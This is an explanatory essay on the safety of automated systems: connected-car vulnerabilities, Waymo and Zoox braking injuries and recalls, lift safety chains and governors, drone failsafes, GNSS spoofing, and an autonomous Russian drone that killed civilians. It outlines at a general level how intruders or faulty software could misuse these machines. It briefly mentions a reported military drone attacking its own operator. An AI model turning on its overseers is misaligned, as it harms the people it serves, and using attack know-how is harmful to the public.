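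The car's own electronics are still not safe. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025), in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, link nearly 67% of reported automotive vulnerabilities to the chip platforms inside cars. The studies use different datasets and categories, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. A share that has almost tripled can also still be a minority. The counts partly reflect where researchers look, since a website is easier to test than a brake controller.

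The change affects what an intruder can do. A flaw in a server may expose every connected car of a brand, but usually only to the commands that the maker offers owners in an app, such as unlocking. An intruder who reaches the update channel, which runs through the same cloud platforms, is not limited to those commands. A flaw in the car itself is harder to reach but may give an intruder control over more of the car's functions, as it did in the Leaf.

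### When the authorised software gets it wrong

Researchers carried out all four break-ins as demonstrations. Most of the injuries on record come from driving software that companies installed.

In late August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported that US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records showed about two dozen injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including sprains, back pain and whiplash. These employees sit in self-driving cars and supervise software that is still in development. 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026) reports 16 injuries at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Most resulted from hard braking or sudden swerves, without any collision. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked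 for no known reason.

False alarms of this kind are hard to eliminate. The software estimates how likely it is that something in the road is a real obstacle, and its developers choose how high that estimate must be before the car brakes. If they set the threshold low, the car stops for shadows and blowing plastic bags, but if they set it high, it may brake too late for a child. Better sensors and training reduce both errors, but with the same sensors and training, reducing one tends to increase the other.

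NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after two of its test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to change their braking, and NHTSA later closed the case because it considered the problem solved. But test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

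It is hard to say how common such injuries are, because the companies do not publish how many miles their test drivers cover. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* links the rise in injuries to Waymo's expansion into new cities, which means more testing. Paying passengers also ride with more mature software than test drivers do. Still, a seated adult who expects the car to make mistakes can evidently suffer a long-lasting injury without the car hitting anything.

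Waymo's 2026 recalls mostly concern the opposite error, where the car keeps going when it should stop. In April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and drove in anyway. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company sent the whole fleet an interim update the same day and started a recall four days later. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) notes that the June recall over closed freeway construction zones followed at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

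Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, a problem the June recall had evidently not fixed, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other covers junctions where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo had a collision after following the directions of a police officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

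A software recall can reach a company-owned fleet within hours, whereas the Jeep recall took two years to reach nearly everyone. But a quick repair may not fix the problem. Waymo updated its whole fleet in November 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it.

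### Crash rates, and who measured them

These failures need to be compared with human driving. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, published an independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

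Robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes, while around half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported. To make the comparison fair, the institute's researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. The main result is based on 64 crashes of driverless Waymos, so the figures for single cities are uncertain. Their crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

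Waymo claims similar results in its own analysis of about 171 million miles up to December 2025, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The close match on injury crashes makes it less likely that Waymo chose its method to make itself look good, although both studies rely on mileage figures that only Waymo can supply. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that mistakes by human drivers seemed to have caused most of them.

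*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers that we don't know. The uncertainty is large for deaths, at least. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would kill about three people over the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo claimed by June 2026, so a difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance.

These results are weak evidence about other companies. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis crash four to eight times as often as human drivers. IIHS says only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so any crash rate for Tesla depends on an estimate of how far its cars have driven. The earlier results also don't apply to privately owned cars with supervised software, where an inattentive driver is part of the risk.

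Waymo nevertheless has a strong case on injury crashes. Its cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers would in the same cities, even though they make mistakes that few humans would. But a crash rate leaves out injuries from hard braking without a collision, and it is a poor measure of the risk from rare events such as a break-in or a bad update.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

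Suppose two cars are travelling on a motorway at 110 km/h (about 30.6 metres per second), with the second 1.5 seconds, or 45.8 metres, behind the first. The software in the first car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

A car that brakes steadily stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, so the first car stops in 58.4 metres. The second covers 45.8 metres before its driver reacts and another 66.7 metres while braking, a total of 112.5 metres. The original gap plus the first car's stopping distance gives it only 104.2 metres, about 8 metres too little. It hits the first car, which has already stopped, at about 39 km/h.

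The driver behind has used up the whole gap by reacting, and will crash if they brake any less hard than the first car. A gap of 1.8 seconds would have been enough. The first car's software cannot choose the gap behind it, but it can measure that gap with a rear-facing sensor and brake more gently if the obstacle may not be real.

Stopping a car can be dangerous. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that halted in a freeway lane, after which there was a crash. Using a remote command to stop a hijacked or malfunctioning car could produce the same situation.

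### Safeguards inside the car

Separating a car's networks limits what an attacker can do after breaking into one of them. In 2020, the British consumer group Which? said that experts had broken into the entertainment system of a Volkswagen Polo and found a weakness in a part that can switch traction control on or off. Volkswagen replied, in ITV News' *Security flaws in Ford and VW connected cars could pose risk* (2020), that the system was in a separate domain and that nobody could influence critical controllers "unnoticed", which is a weaker claim than saying nobody could influence them at all. The barriers between networks are also software, and the Leaf and ID.4 researchers both got beyond the entertainment system. Newer cars therefore add an authentication code to important messages, so that the steering controller can reject a request from a device that lacks the right key.

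Signed updates protect the controllers' programs. The maker uses a secret key to produce a signature for each update, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key before installing the update. In the 2015 Jeep, a chip that linked the entertainment system to the driving network accepted new software without such a check. With signatures, an intruder on the maker's server cannot install a program without also getting the secret key. But a signature only proves where the software came from, not that it is safe. Waymo's school-bus update was genuine, and the servers accepted the unlocking commands that Shah and Curry sent as genuine too.

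The third safeguard is to limit what a driver-assistance computer may command. The steering controller can cap the force it accepts from lane keeping, and UN vehicle rules require that a driver be able to override lane-keeping steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the effort of lifting a five-kilogram bag. The Jeep had a similar limit, which blocked sudden turns of the wheel above 5 mph. A cap works best when a separate controller enforces it, since an intruder would then have to break into both that controller and the driver-assistance computer.

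Braking is harder to limit, because a car about to hit a pedestrian needs all its braking force. Makers usually limit braking by adaptive cruise control to about 3.5 m/s² at motorway speeds and leave harder braking to the emergency function, which should require stronger evidence of an obstacle. If the first car in the motorway example had braked at 3.5 m/s², it would have taken 133 metres to stop and the driver behind would have had about 67 metres to spare.

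A robotaxi can't rely on such limits as much. Nobody is at the wheel to brake or steer harder when the software does too little, so the software must be allowed to brake fully and to steer at any speed. Waymo fits its cars with backup computers, brakes and steering, which help when a part breaks but may not help when the main computer misreads the road.

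## Lifts: what software can and cannot override

A lift controller makes far fewer decisions than a car's driving software. It chooses which call to answer, how fast to travel and when to open the doors, and separate equipment can stop the lift if the controller gets any of these badly wrong. In a modern lift in good repair, faulty or hostile control software should therefore not be able to drop passengers down the shaft or move the lift while someone is in the doorway, though it can still trap people. The protection is weaker in lifts with a worn brake and in older lifts, which lack some of the equipment.

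### The safety chain and the brake

Each landing door in a lift has a lock with an electrical contact, and so does the door of the car, the cabin that passengers ride in. Installers wire these contacts in series with stop buttons, limit switches at both ends of the shaft and several other switches, forming a circuit called the safety chain. A single open contact breaks the circuit, so it is already broken if the controller signals the motor to start while the doors are open.

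Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) regulates lifts. Its *Code of Practice on the Design and Construction of Lifts and Escalators* (2014) describes safety contacts that directly cut the supply to the contactors, the heavy-duty switches that feed the motor. The controller can keep sending start commands, but the motor has no electricity while any of these contacts is open. The brake also loses its current, which makes its pads close on a drum and hold the car still.

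The doors also have a mechanical safeguard. In most lifts the landing doors have no motor. When the car arrives, a part on its door engages rollers on the landing lock, releases the lock and pulls the landing door open. A false "open" command can't open a landing door onto an empty shaft because nothing is there to pull it.

A door contact shows only that a lift's door is closed, and a passenger can still be hurt behind a closed door. Hindustan Times' *12-year-old dies after getting trapped in lift of Pune housing society* (2025) describes a boy whose leg slipped through a gap in an old-style iron-strip door while the lift was moving. Police were still checking whether a technical fault or poor maintenance had contributed.

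### Why an almost empty lift goes up

Cutting the power stops the motor, but gravity still acts on the car. The ropes run from the car over a motor-driven grooved wheel and down to a counterweight. The counterweight typically weighs as much as the empty car plus half the rated load, so the motor only has to lift the difference. Andrew (2023) explains in *Uncontrolled Overspeed* that a car with no working brake will run away upwards unless its passengers weigh more than half the rated load.

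A lift with a rated load of 700 kg, or nine people, might have a car that also weighs 700 kg and a counterweight of 1,050 kg. With two 75 kg passengers, the car side weighs 850 kg, which is 200 kg less than the counterweight. That difference has to move a total of 1,900 kg, so without friction the car accelerates upwards at 9.81 × 200 / 1,900, or about 1 m/s². After five seconds it would be rising at roughly 5 m/s.

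In April 2018, two people were riding a lift with that rated load to the 15th floor of a Hong Kong apartment block. According to EMSD's *Technical Investigation Report on Lift Incident at Waterside Plaza* (2018), the motor stopped at their floor but the doors did not open. The car then kept rising past the 46th floor and hit the ceiling of the shaft, seriously injuring both passengers. Metal debris from a damaged ring had jammed the plunger that works the brake, so the brake could not close.

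The controller recorded a series of faults on the way up, and the car passed the final limit switch above the top floor. Neither the controller nor the switch could stop the car, because they could only cut the power, which was already off, and apply the brake, which had failed.

Newer lifts have separate protection against travelling upward too fast, such as a brake that grips the ropes or a device that stops the counterweight. In *How safe are Hong Kong's lifts?*, Sum quotes experts who said that lifts more than two decades old lacked a device that could have prevented the crash. More than half of the city's lifts may not have had one at the time.

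### The governor, the safety gear and the buffers

Passengers are more afraid of falling, although Andrew says the ropes almost never fail. The main protection against a fall is the overspeed governor, a wheel that a separate rope turns as the car moves. In a common design, weights on the wheel swing outwards as it spins faster. At a set speed they open a switch in the safety chain. If the car keeps accelerating, the governor grips its rope, which pulls a lever on the car. The lever engages the safety gear, a set of jaws or wedges that clamp onto the steel guide rails. The governor and safety gear work without power or a signal from the controller.

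EN 81-20, the European standard for building lifts, sets limits on the speed at which the governor trips. For a lift rated at 1.6 m/s, the minimum is 115% of the rated speed, or 1.84 m/s. Engineers usually quote the maximum as 1.25v + 0.25/v, where v is the rated speed in metres per second, which gives about 2.16 m/s. Andrew gives a simpler maximum of 125% of the rated speed, which would be 2.00 m/s.

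If every rope broke while the car was descending at 1.6 m/s, it would reach 2.16 m/s in about 0.06 seconds, after falling 11 cm. The safety gear would then need more distance to engage and stop the car. A technician sets the tripping speed on the governor itself, so the control software cannot raise it. Most lifts also act earlier. Andrew says they typically switch off the drive and apply the normal brake at about 10% above the rated speed, which is 1.76 m/s in this example.

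Safety gear has worked in real rope failures. The Standard's *EMSD investigates snapped elevator cable at Sham Shui Po building* reports that all four ropes of a 1979 lift broke after its drive machine came out of position. The safety gear stopped the car just below the first-floor landing, and nobody was hurt.

A lift's brake can hold only so much weight, however. In October 2014, 31 people crowded into a Hong Kong lift built for 21. EMSD's *Technical Investigation Report on Lift Incident at Selwyn Factory Building* (2015) found that the overload alarms went off and the doors stayed open, as they should. The brake was rated for 125% of the normal load, but the passengers weighed at least 125.5%, and the force of the last two stepping in briefly raised the load to 126–127%. The car began to slide. Those two jumped out, but brake pads grip less well once the drum is moving, so the car kept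 sliding.

The governor tripped at 1.37 m/s on a lift rated at 1.0 m/s. This is more than 125% of the rated speed but less than the 1.5 m/s that the longer formula allows, and EMSD accepted it under its own code. The safety gear slowed the car several times but couldn't stop it, because the 29 people still inside weighed 116.6% of the rated load. The car reached 5.1 m/s before it hit the buffer, a spring at the bottom of the shaft, and all 29 were injured. EMSD also found that the maintenance contractor had put too few resources into the lift and that the governor's rope had worked loose.

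Buffers are meant for a car that overruns the bottom floor at roughly its normal speed, but this one was going five times as fast. They do even less for a car running away upwards. The counterweight lands on its own buffer, but momentum keeps the car rising. At 5 m/s it would rise another 1.3 metres, if the shaft had room, and then drop until the ropes pulled tight.

A governor can also fail without anyone noticing. EMSD's *Technical Investigation Report on Lift Incident at 478-480 King's Road, North Point* describes a lift that fell in March 2013. Rust and a deformed, wrongly connected spring kept the governor from catching, so it never triggered the safety gear. Hackers can't tamper with a mechanical governor remotely, but it only protects passengers if somebody maintains it.

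### Moving with the doors open

The rule that open doors stop the motor has one exception. When people get in or out, the ropes stretch or shorten slightly, and the car floor is no longer level with the landing. The controller may correct this while the doors are open, so a special circuit bypasses the door contacts near a landing. Standards limit the distance and speed of this movement, but a control fault could do the most harm during it because a passenger may be halfway through the door.

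EN 81-20 therefore requires separate protection against unintended movement. The rule, quoted in Tanno's *Understanding the Requirements of the New EN-81 Standards*, covers any single failure of the lift machine or the "drive control system". The protection must detect that the car is leaving the landing, stop it and keep it stopped. It must not depend on the parts that normally control or stop the lift, unless those parts have a backup and monitor themselves. Often a simple circuit detects that the car has moved away from the landing lock and cuts the current to a solenoid, which releases the stopping device.

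Tanno questions how well this works in practice. He thinks the permitted stopping distance of 1.2 metres may be optimistic, because the sensor, the solenoid and the moving parts each add a delay while the car accelerates. The rule also doesn't cover ropes slipping on the drive wheel. Extra brakes on that wheel wouldn't help, because the ropes would slide over it even if it stood still. Maintenance should catch worn ropes before they slip, but according to Tanno, engineers have an average of 12 minutes for their checks.

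A hostile command would count as a single failure if everything else worked. If the brake that should stop the car was already weak, there would be two failures, which is more than the rule requires the equipment to handle.

A weak brake can be fatal without any hostile command. In May 2018 a lift opened its doors at the seventh floor of Paris Court, a Hong Kong apartment block. EMSD found that the brake was too weak to stop the car completely, so the car kept rising as a 64-year-old woman stepped in. South China Morning Post's *Badly lubricated brakes caused fatal Hong Kong lift accident, government finds* reports that the doors trapped her leg and the lift dragged her upwards before she fell down the shaft.

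Debris, rust, poor lubrication and overloading caused these accidents. They show that the usual weak point is a neglected part, and an intruder who wanted to cause a fall would probably also need a lift with a neglected part. Investigators examined these accidents because they were serious, so they do not show how often lifts hurt people.

### What the controller can still do

An intruder or a software fault can trap passengers by stopping the lift between floors or keeping the doors shut at a landing. The controller can also ignore calls or skip a floor, and no interlock will correct this.

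The consequences are worse in an emergency. In many buildings, firefighters can use a key switch to bring a lift to the entrance floor and then control it from inside the car. The controller normally carries out these commands, so damaged or altered software could prevent firefighters from using the lift. If the emergency phone depends on the same electronics or network, one fault could trap a passenger and stop them from calling for help.

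That combination occurred near Pune on 18 November 2026, apparently without any attack. A 19-year-old engineering student was alone in a university lift after classes when it stopped because of repeated power failures. Hindustan Times' *Student stuck in varsity campus lift for 14 hours* reports that the emergency alarm did not alert anyone on the ground floor. She had no mobile signal in the shaft, and her phone battery ran out about 5.30 pm. Her parents, university staff and police searched through the night without finding her. She got out around 6 am, shaken but unhurt.

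The lift was only about 18 months old and had a backup system that should have taken it to the ground floor in a power cut. A university spokesman suggested that rapid power fluctuations had disrupted the switch to the generator and put the lift into maintenance mode. The university counted five or six interruptions within five minutes, according to Free Press Journal's *Pune*. The spokesman's explanation is provisional, because the university and the manufacturer were still investigating. It is also uncertain exactly how long the student was trapped. In EdexLive's *College student rescued after 12-hour ordeal in lift*, a police inspector says that the lift stopped between 6 and 7 pm and that she got out at about 7 am.

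A more ordinary danger is poor levelling, where the car stops a few centimetres above or below the landing and people can trip on the step. In EMSD's list of equipment failures from October 2024 to September 2025, the first three entries involve passengers who tripped this way after an electrical component malfunctioned. An error in the control software could have the same effect, and the safety chain would not prevent it because the car would be within the zone where the doors are allowed to open.

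Software can also wear out the parts that protect passengers. The ring in the Waterside Plaza brake broke up after repeated hammering, and a controller that applied and released the brake more often than necessary would speed up such damage. Inspections might not catch the damage in time. A maintenance worker had visited that lift 13 days before the crash, and an engineer had examined it under load less than three months before.

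A motor that keeps running at the wrong time can do damage much faster. The Standard's *EMSD investigates elevator cable snap incident in Kwai Chung* describes a lift car that got stuck in its shaft while the drive wheel kept turning, until all four ropes broke. The safety gear held the car and nobody was injured. EMSD lists a similar case from April 2024, in which a lift lost its suspension belts.

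### Safety devices that run on software

Manufacturers have begun to replace some mechanical safety devices with electronics. Major's *EN 81:20/50 as a Key Driver for Technological Innovation* describes a lift with no conventional governor and no mechanical limit switches. Sensors read the car's exact position from a magnetic strip in the shaft, and a safety computer calculates its speed. An electromagnet holds the safety gear open against a spring. If the car goes too fast, the computer switches off the magnet and the spring engages the gear.

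This design saves space and has fewer parts that wear out. Major also expects it to react faster than a mechanical governor, and possibly to detect an overspeed before it becomes critical. He is a consultant and used to run the British arm of Wittur, a maker of lift components, so he knows the equipment well but comes from an industry that sells it. He acknowledges that the system needs a regularly checked backup power supply and more skilled installers.

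In such a lift, software sets the speed at which the safety gear engages, so the safety computer must meet a much stricter standard than the program that answers calls. EN 81-20 assigns safety functions a safety integrity level, or SIL, which limits how often they may fail dangerously. The general scale runs from 1 to 4, and lifts use levels up to 3. For a function in continuous use, SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years. Across 100,000 lifts, that limit would allow nearly 90 such failures a year, though most would hurt someone only if something else went wrong at the same time.

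The hourly figure applies to random faults, such as a failed chip. Developers have to prevent programming errors through careful design, independent checks and testing. Deliberate tampering is a separate problem, because an intruder could change a program after it has passed these tests.

Tampering could also make the safety gear engage when nothing was wrong. The gear has to be strong enough to stop a full car after the ropes have broken, so it stops a nearly empty one much more violently. Andrew calculates that, with broken ropes, gear that decelerates a full car at 1 g, the most the standard allows, would decelerate an empty one at 3 g if the car weighs as much as its rated load. The stop is gentler when the ropes are intact, but he still concludes that safety gear is not a desirable way to stop a moving car with passengers in it, particularly if they are frail or elderly.

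### Remote monitoring and ISO 8102-20

An intruder needs some kind of connection to change a lift's software, and the maintenance services that collect data on doors and motors have added many. A monitoring unit that only reads sensors cannot move the car, but an intruder could do more through a service that can also restart the controller or change its settings. Major mentions easy connection to cloud monitoring as one advantage of the new electronic safety gear.

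Liftinstituut, a company that certifies lifts, says the growth of remote applications prompted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write a cybersecurity standard for lifts, ISO 8102-20. ISO published it in August 2022 as *Electrical requirements for lifts, escalators and moving walks*. It draws heavily on a series of standards for industrial control systems and covers a lift's safety and alarm functions, including the emergency phone, as well as the functions that keep it running.

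A revision was open for voting from April to June 2026. The draft, ISO's *Electrical requirements for lifts, escalators and moving walks* (2026), counts a change to a setting as a change to the software, which is sensible because a wrong setting can be as dangerous as faulty code. It applies least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs, and it requires manufacturers to test for vulnerabilities and deliver security patches promptly. Its rules for updates include protecting people during the update, checking that the new software is compatible, and recovering if the software fails validation. The draft also counts a laptop that a technician plugs in during a visit as a connection.

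Neither the draft nor the 2022 edition applies to lifts installed before it was published. This leaves out many lifts, because they stay in service for decades. The one at Waterside Plaza was 27 years old when it crashed. Older lifts often have no outside connection, which protects them from remote intruders until the owner adds a monitoring unit.

The standard also excludes cloud services, although it covers the lift's connection to them. If an intruder took over a maintenance company's server and sent commands with valid credentials, the lift might accept them, as the cars that Shah and Curry unlocked did. A mechanical governor and a working brake would still limit what those commands could do.

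## Drones: what happens when control is lost in flight

A drone falls if it loses power, unlike a lift, which stops. To keep it in the air, its rotors must push air downwards with a force equal to its weight throughout the flight. A fall from 120 metres, a common legal height limit for small drones, would take about five seconds without air resistance.

On a four-rotor drone, losing one motor can be as bad as losing all four. Two rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise so that their twisting forces cancel out. If one stops, its corner drops and the drone starts to spin. Some flight controllers then try to land the drone on the other three. CHIRP (2022), a British confidential reporting programme for aviation safety, describes a DJI Matrice 300 that attempted this from 63 metres during a night search for a missing person. It flew in a rapidly descending arc until it hit the ground. Drones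 with six or eight rotors can usually stay in the air if one fails. A fixed-wing drone can glide without power, but it can't stop in mid-air.

Drones therefore have failsafes instead of a safe state. A failsafe is an action the flight controller takes automatically when it loses something it needs, such as the radio link. Each failsafe depends on other equipment that may also have failed.

### Losing the radio, the position or the battery

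If a drone receives no radio signal from the pilot for a few seconds, its flight controller starts an action chosen before take-off. Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"* lists the usual options as hovering, landing immediately and returning home. To return home, the drone typically climbs to a preset height, flies straight to the stored take-off position and descends.

Hovering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. Landing at once is sensible over a field but dangerous over a motorway. A drone returning home may hit a crane taller than its preset return height, and if it was launched from a boat, the boat may have moved from the stored position.

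The return also depends on satellite positioning and a compass. Without them, according to Monitor.hr, the drone switches to a manual mode in which the wind can carry it away. It can still keep itself level, but a wind of 10 m/s moves it 600 metres in a minute. A pilot can correct the drift by hand unless the radio link is also lost.

In November 2020, a police drone in Poole lost its control link, hit a house and ended up on a balcony. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) explains in its *DJI Matrice M210, anniversary statement* (2021) that a technical fault and strong wind carried the drone out of sight before it lost the link. A battery had disconnected, and the pilot did not get enough information about what this meant. The AAIB's *Final Report UAV DJ Matrice M210, manoeuvring, Poole Dorset UK* (2022) concludes that the drone was landing automatically when it hit the house.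 DroneDJ (2022) reports that the AAIB asked DJI, the manufacturer, to change its wind warnings and explain partial battery disconnection in the manual.

When its battery runs low, a drone usually returns home. If the charge drops further, it usually lands wherever it is. This works only if the battery reading is right. In Jersey in 2017, a drone showed 12 minutes of flight time left when all four motors stopped. They restarted a second later, but the AAIB found that this was too late to prevent a crash at "considerable speed". DJI traced the fault to the battery's firmware and issued an update.

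Overruling a failsafe can also go wrong. According to the AAIB (2026), a pilot using a drone to search for a missing person in County Durham in December 2025 cancelled its automatic return and flew it manually. The drone then had a collision.

A wrong sensor reading can make a working controller fly a drone into danger. At a rehearsal or show in Durham in March 2025, one of 540 drones climbed out of formation. The AAIB (2025) reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height. The software calculated that the drone was descending and added thrust to compensate. The motors cut out automatically when the drone was at 196 metres and well outside its permitted area, and it fell into a hedge.

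### False satellite signals

An attacker can also make a drone miscalculate its position by sending it fake satellite signals, which engineers call spoofing. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) explains that these signals are relatively easy to imitate because they are weak at the Earth's surface, public and unprotected.

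An attacker can send a drone off course without breaking into any software. Suppose a drone is hovering over a field when false signals shift its calculated position 50 metres to the east. The drone's controller flies it 50 metres west to correct an error that does not exist, while the pilot's map shows it in the right place. If the radio link then fails, the return-home function takes the drone to the wrong spot.

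*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that spoofing has interfered with US border drones' missions. The survey also finds that authenticated satellite signals, which a receiver can check for forgery, remain largely unavailable to civilian drone users. Europe's Galileo satellites began an authenticated civilian service in 2025, but it helps only drones whose receivers check the authentication data.

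A drone can also check its satellite position against its motion sensors or camera. A false position that jumps 50 metres is easy to reject, but one that drifts by a few centimetres a second looks much like ordinary sensor error. According to the survey, machine learning is a promising way to detect this slow drift. However, developers have few realistic examples to train it on, small drones have little computing power, and detectors are hard to validate in real flight.

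Drones that fly in a group can check for false satellite signals by comparing their distances from one another. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) points out that this check fails if the signals shift every drone's position by the same amount, because the distances between them stay the same. It proposes giving some of the drones a trusted position reference that does not come from satellites. In a simulation with eight drones, this cut the position error of the others from about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres. Real flights would add wind, vibration and poor visibility.

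### The police drone in West Bridgford

At about 4.23 am on 1 June 2026, police in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, were using a Matrice 300 to search for suspects when it fell about 380 feet (116 metres) onto a residential street. Nobody was hurt. UKNIP's *Police Drone Crash in West Bridgford Could Have Killed* summarises the findings that the AAIB published on 12 November.

The cause was mechanical. The drone's four motor arms fold for transport, and a locking collar holds each one in place during flight. The rear right collar had disengaged, and DJI concluded that the arm had not been installed correctly. The pilot had unfolded the arms at the start of his shift, but the force's checklist did not require him to check them again before each flight.

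About four minutes after take-off, the pilot received a message to land and check the arms. According to UKNIP, he began to bring the drone back from about 355 metres away. Nine seconds later, more warnings appeared, including one of a propulsion fault and an instruction to make a forced landing. He looked up and saw the drone falling.

Nine seconds was probably too short to save the drone, because a controlled descent from 116 metres at 5 m/s takes 23 seconds and flying back 355 metres at 20 m/s takes almost 18. By the time the forced-landing message appeared, the pilot could do little to control the drone.

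The AAIB said the drone would probably have caused fatal injuries if it had hit someone. Simple arithmetic supports this. At 116 metres, the 7.2 kg drone had about 8,200 joules of potential energy (7.2 × 9.81 × 116). Air resistance absorbed part of this as it fell. The flight data showed it descending at 3,740 feet per minute (19 m/s) at a height of about 250 feet, when it had roughly 1,300 joules of kinetic energy. Investigators thought it might have sped up after that.

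Under European rules, a drone in the C1 consumer class must either weigh less than 900 grams or transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head in a collision at terminal velocity. The police drone was much too heavy for that class. A 7.2 kg object has 80 joules of kinetic energy after falling 1.1 metres, although a drone that breaks up or strikes at an angle transfers only part of its energy. The AAIB's *Aeryon SkyRanger R60* warns that police drones of this kind can kill or seriously injure people when they fall from fairly low heights.

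The AAIB had investigated three similar Matrice 300 crashes in 2021. Its report *DJI Matrice M300* (2022) describes one in which an arm folded forwards just after launch and two propellers collided. After the West Bridgford crash, the police force required checks of the locking collars, and the National Police Chiefs' Council sent guidance to other forces with the same model. Police in England and Wales made 82,624 drone flights in the year to 31 May 2026, so such falls are probably rare.

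### Injuries beside the machine

Drones can injure the people who work with them even without falling on them. A June 2026 Reuters report, carried by TimesLIVE, describes two hand injuries involving the V-BAT, a military drone from the American company Shield AI that takes off and lands vertically. In the first, a US Navy official's fingers were partially severed during a test, and the company responded with new landing gear and warning stickers near the propeller. On 12 May 2026, the propeller caught the hand of a Romanian navy official on a training boat off Texas, severing two of her fingers and breaking a third.

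Shield AI said the second injury resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but did not specify which procedure. Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to draw conclusions about fault. Even if the company is right, Leveson's objection to blaming operators still applies. An interlock that stopped the propeller when someone reached in would protect people even when they broke a rule about keeping their hands away.

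Reuters also found that crashes had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months. Two people with knowledge of the matter gave Reuters the count, and the company did not comment on it. It said customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that such mishaps are common for this type of drone. Both numbers may be correct, because testing and training are harder on aircraft than routine flying. Nobody outside the company can compare the two fleets' crash rates without the flight hours for each.

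In another test, a V-BAT failed to detect a small Cessna it was supposed to avoid. The Cessna was carrying two Shield AI employees and the young son of one of them, and the adults had to steer it out of the way. Unlike the propeller, the detection software had to interpret the drone's surroundings.

A drone can remain dangerous after it lands. UKNIP's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes Onto Driveway During Delivery in Darlington* quotes a neighbour who heard the propellers still turning while the drone was on the ground. Amazon said an object on a moving vehicle had touched the drone, which "responded as designed and came safely to the ground".

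### A drone that nobody could recall

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that people had sent the drone to a particular petrol station. In the final part of the flight, onboard AI trained to recognise propane tanks chose the target. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

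Ukrainian investigators inferred this from the hardware and software. They found no antennas for remote control, and the Greek newspaper Proto Thema reports that neither this drone nor the five or so flying with it emitted radio signals. The investigators also recovered an Nvidia computing module with unencrypted images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was one of its own.

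The reports disagree about which drone the module came from. The Insider says it was in the wreckage of other Russian drones, while *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) places it in the debris of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could call the drone back. The claim that AI chose the target depends more on Ukrainian analysis of the code.

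People had built and launched this drone to destroy something, so it is not evidence for the 2023 story of a military drone that attacked its own operator. But without a working link, the drone could only continue with what its software had calculated. If the link had worked, a person watching the camera might have seen the building and aborted the attack.

### Geofences, cut-offs, parachutes and distance

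A geofence is a boundary in the drone's software. The controller compares the drone's position with the boundary and stops or turns the drone before it crosses. This prevents many pilot errors, but it relies on a position estimate that a fault or spoofing can corrupt. On Salisbury Plain in December 2025, a fixed-wing test drone flew out of its geofence because a faulty navigation module could not switch to another source of position data. The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) reports that the ground team confirmed the drone was over a safe area and then deliberately brought it down. The company later added the ability to switch sources and a clearer alert for the pilot.

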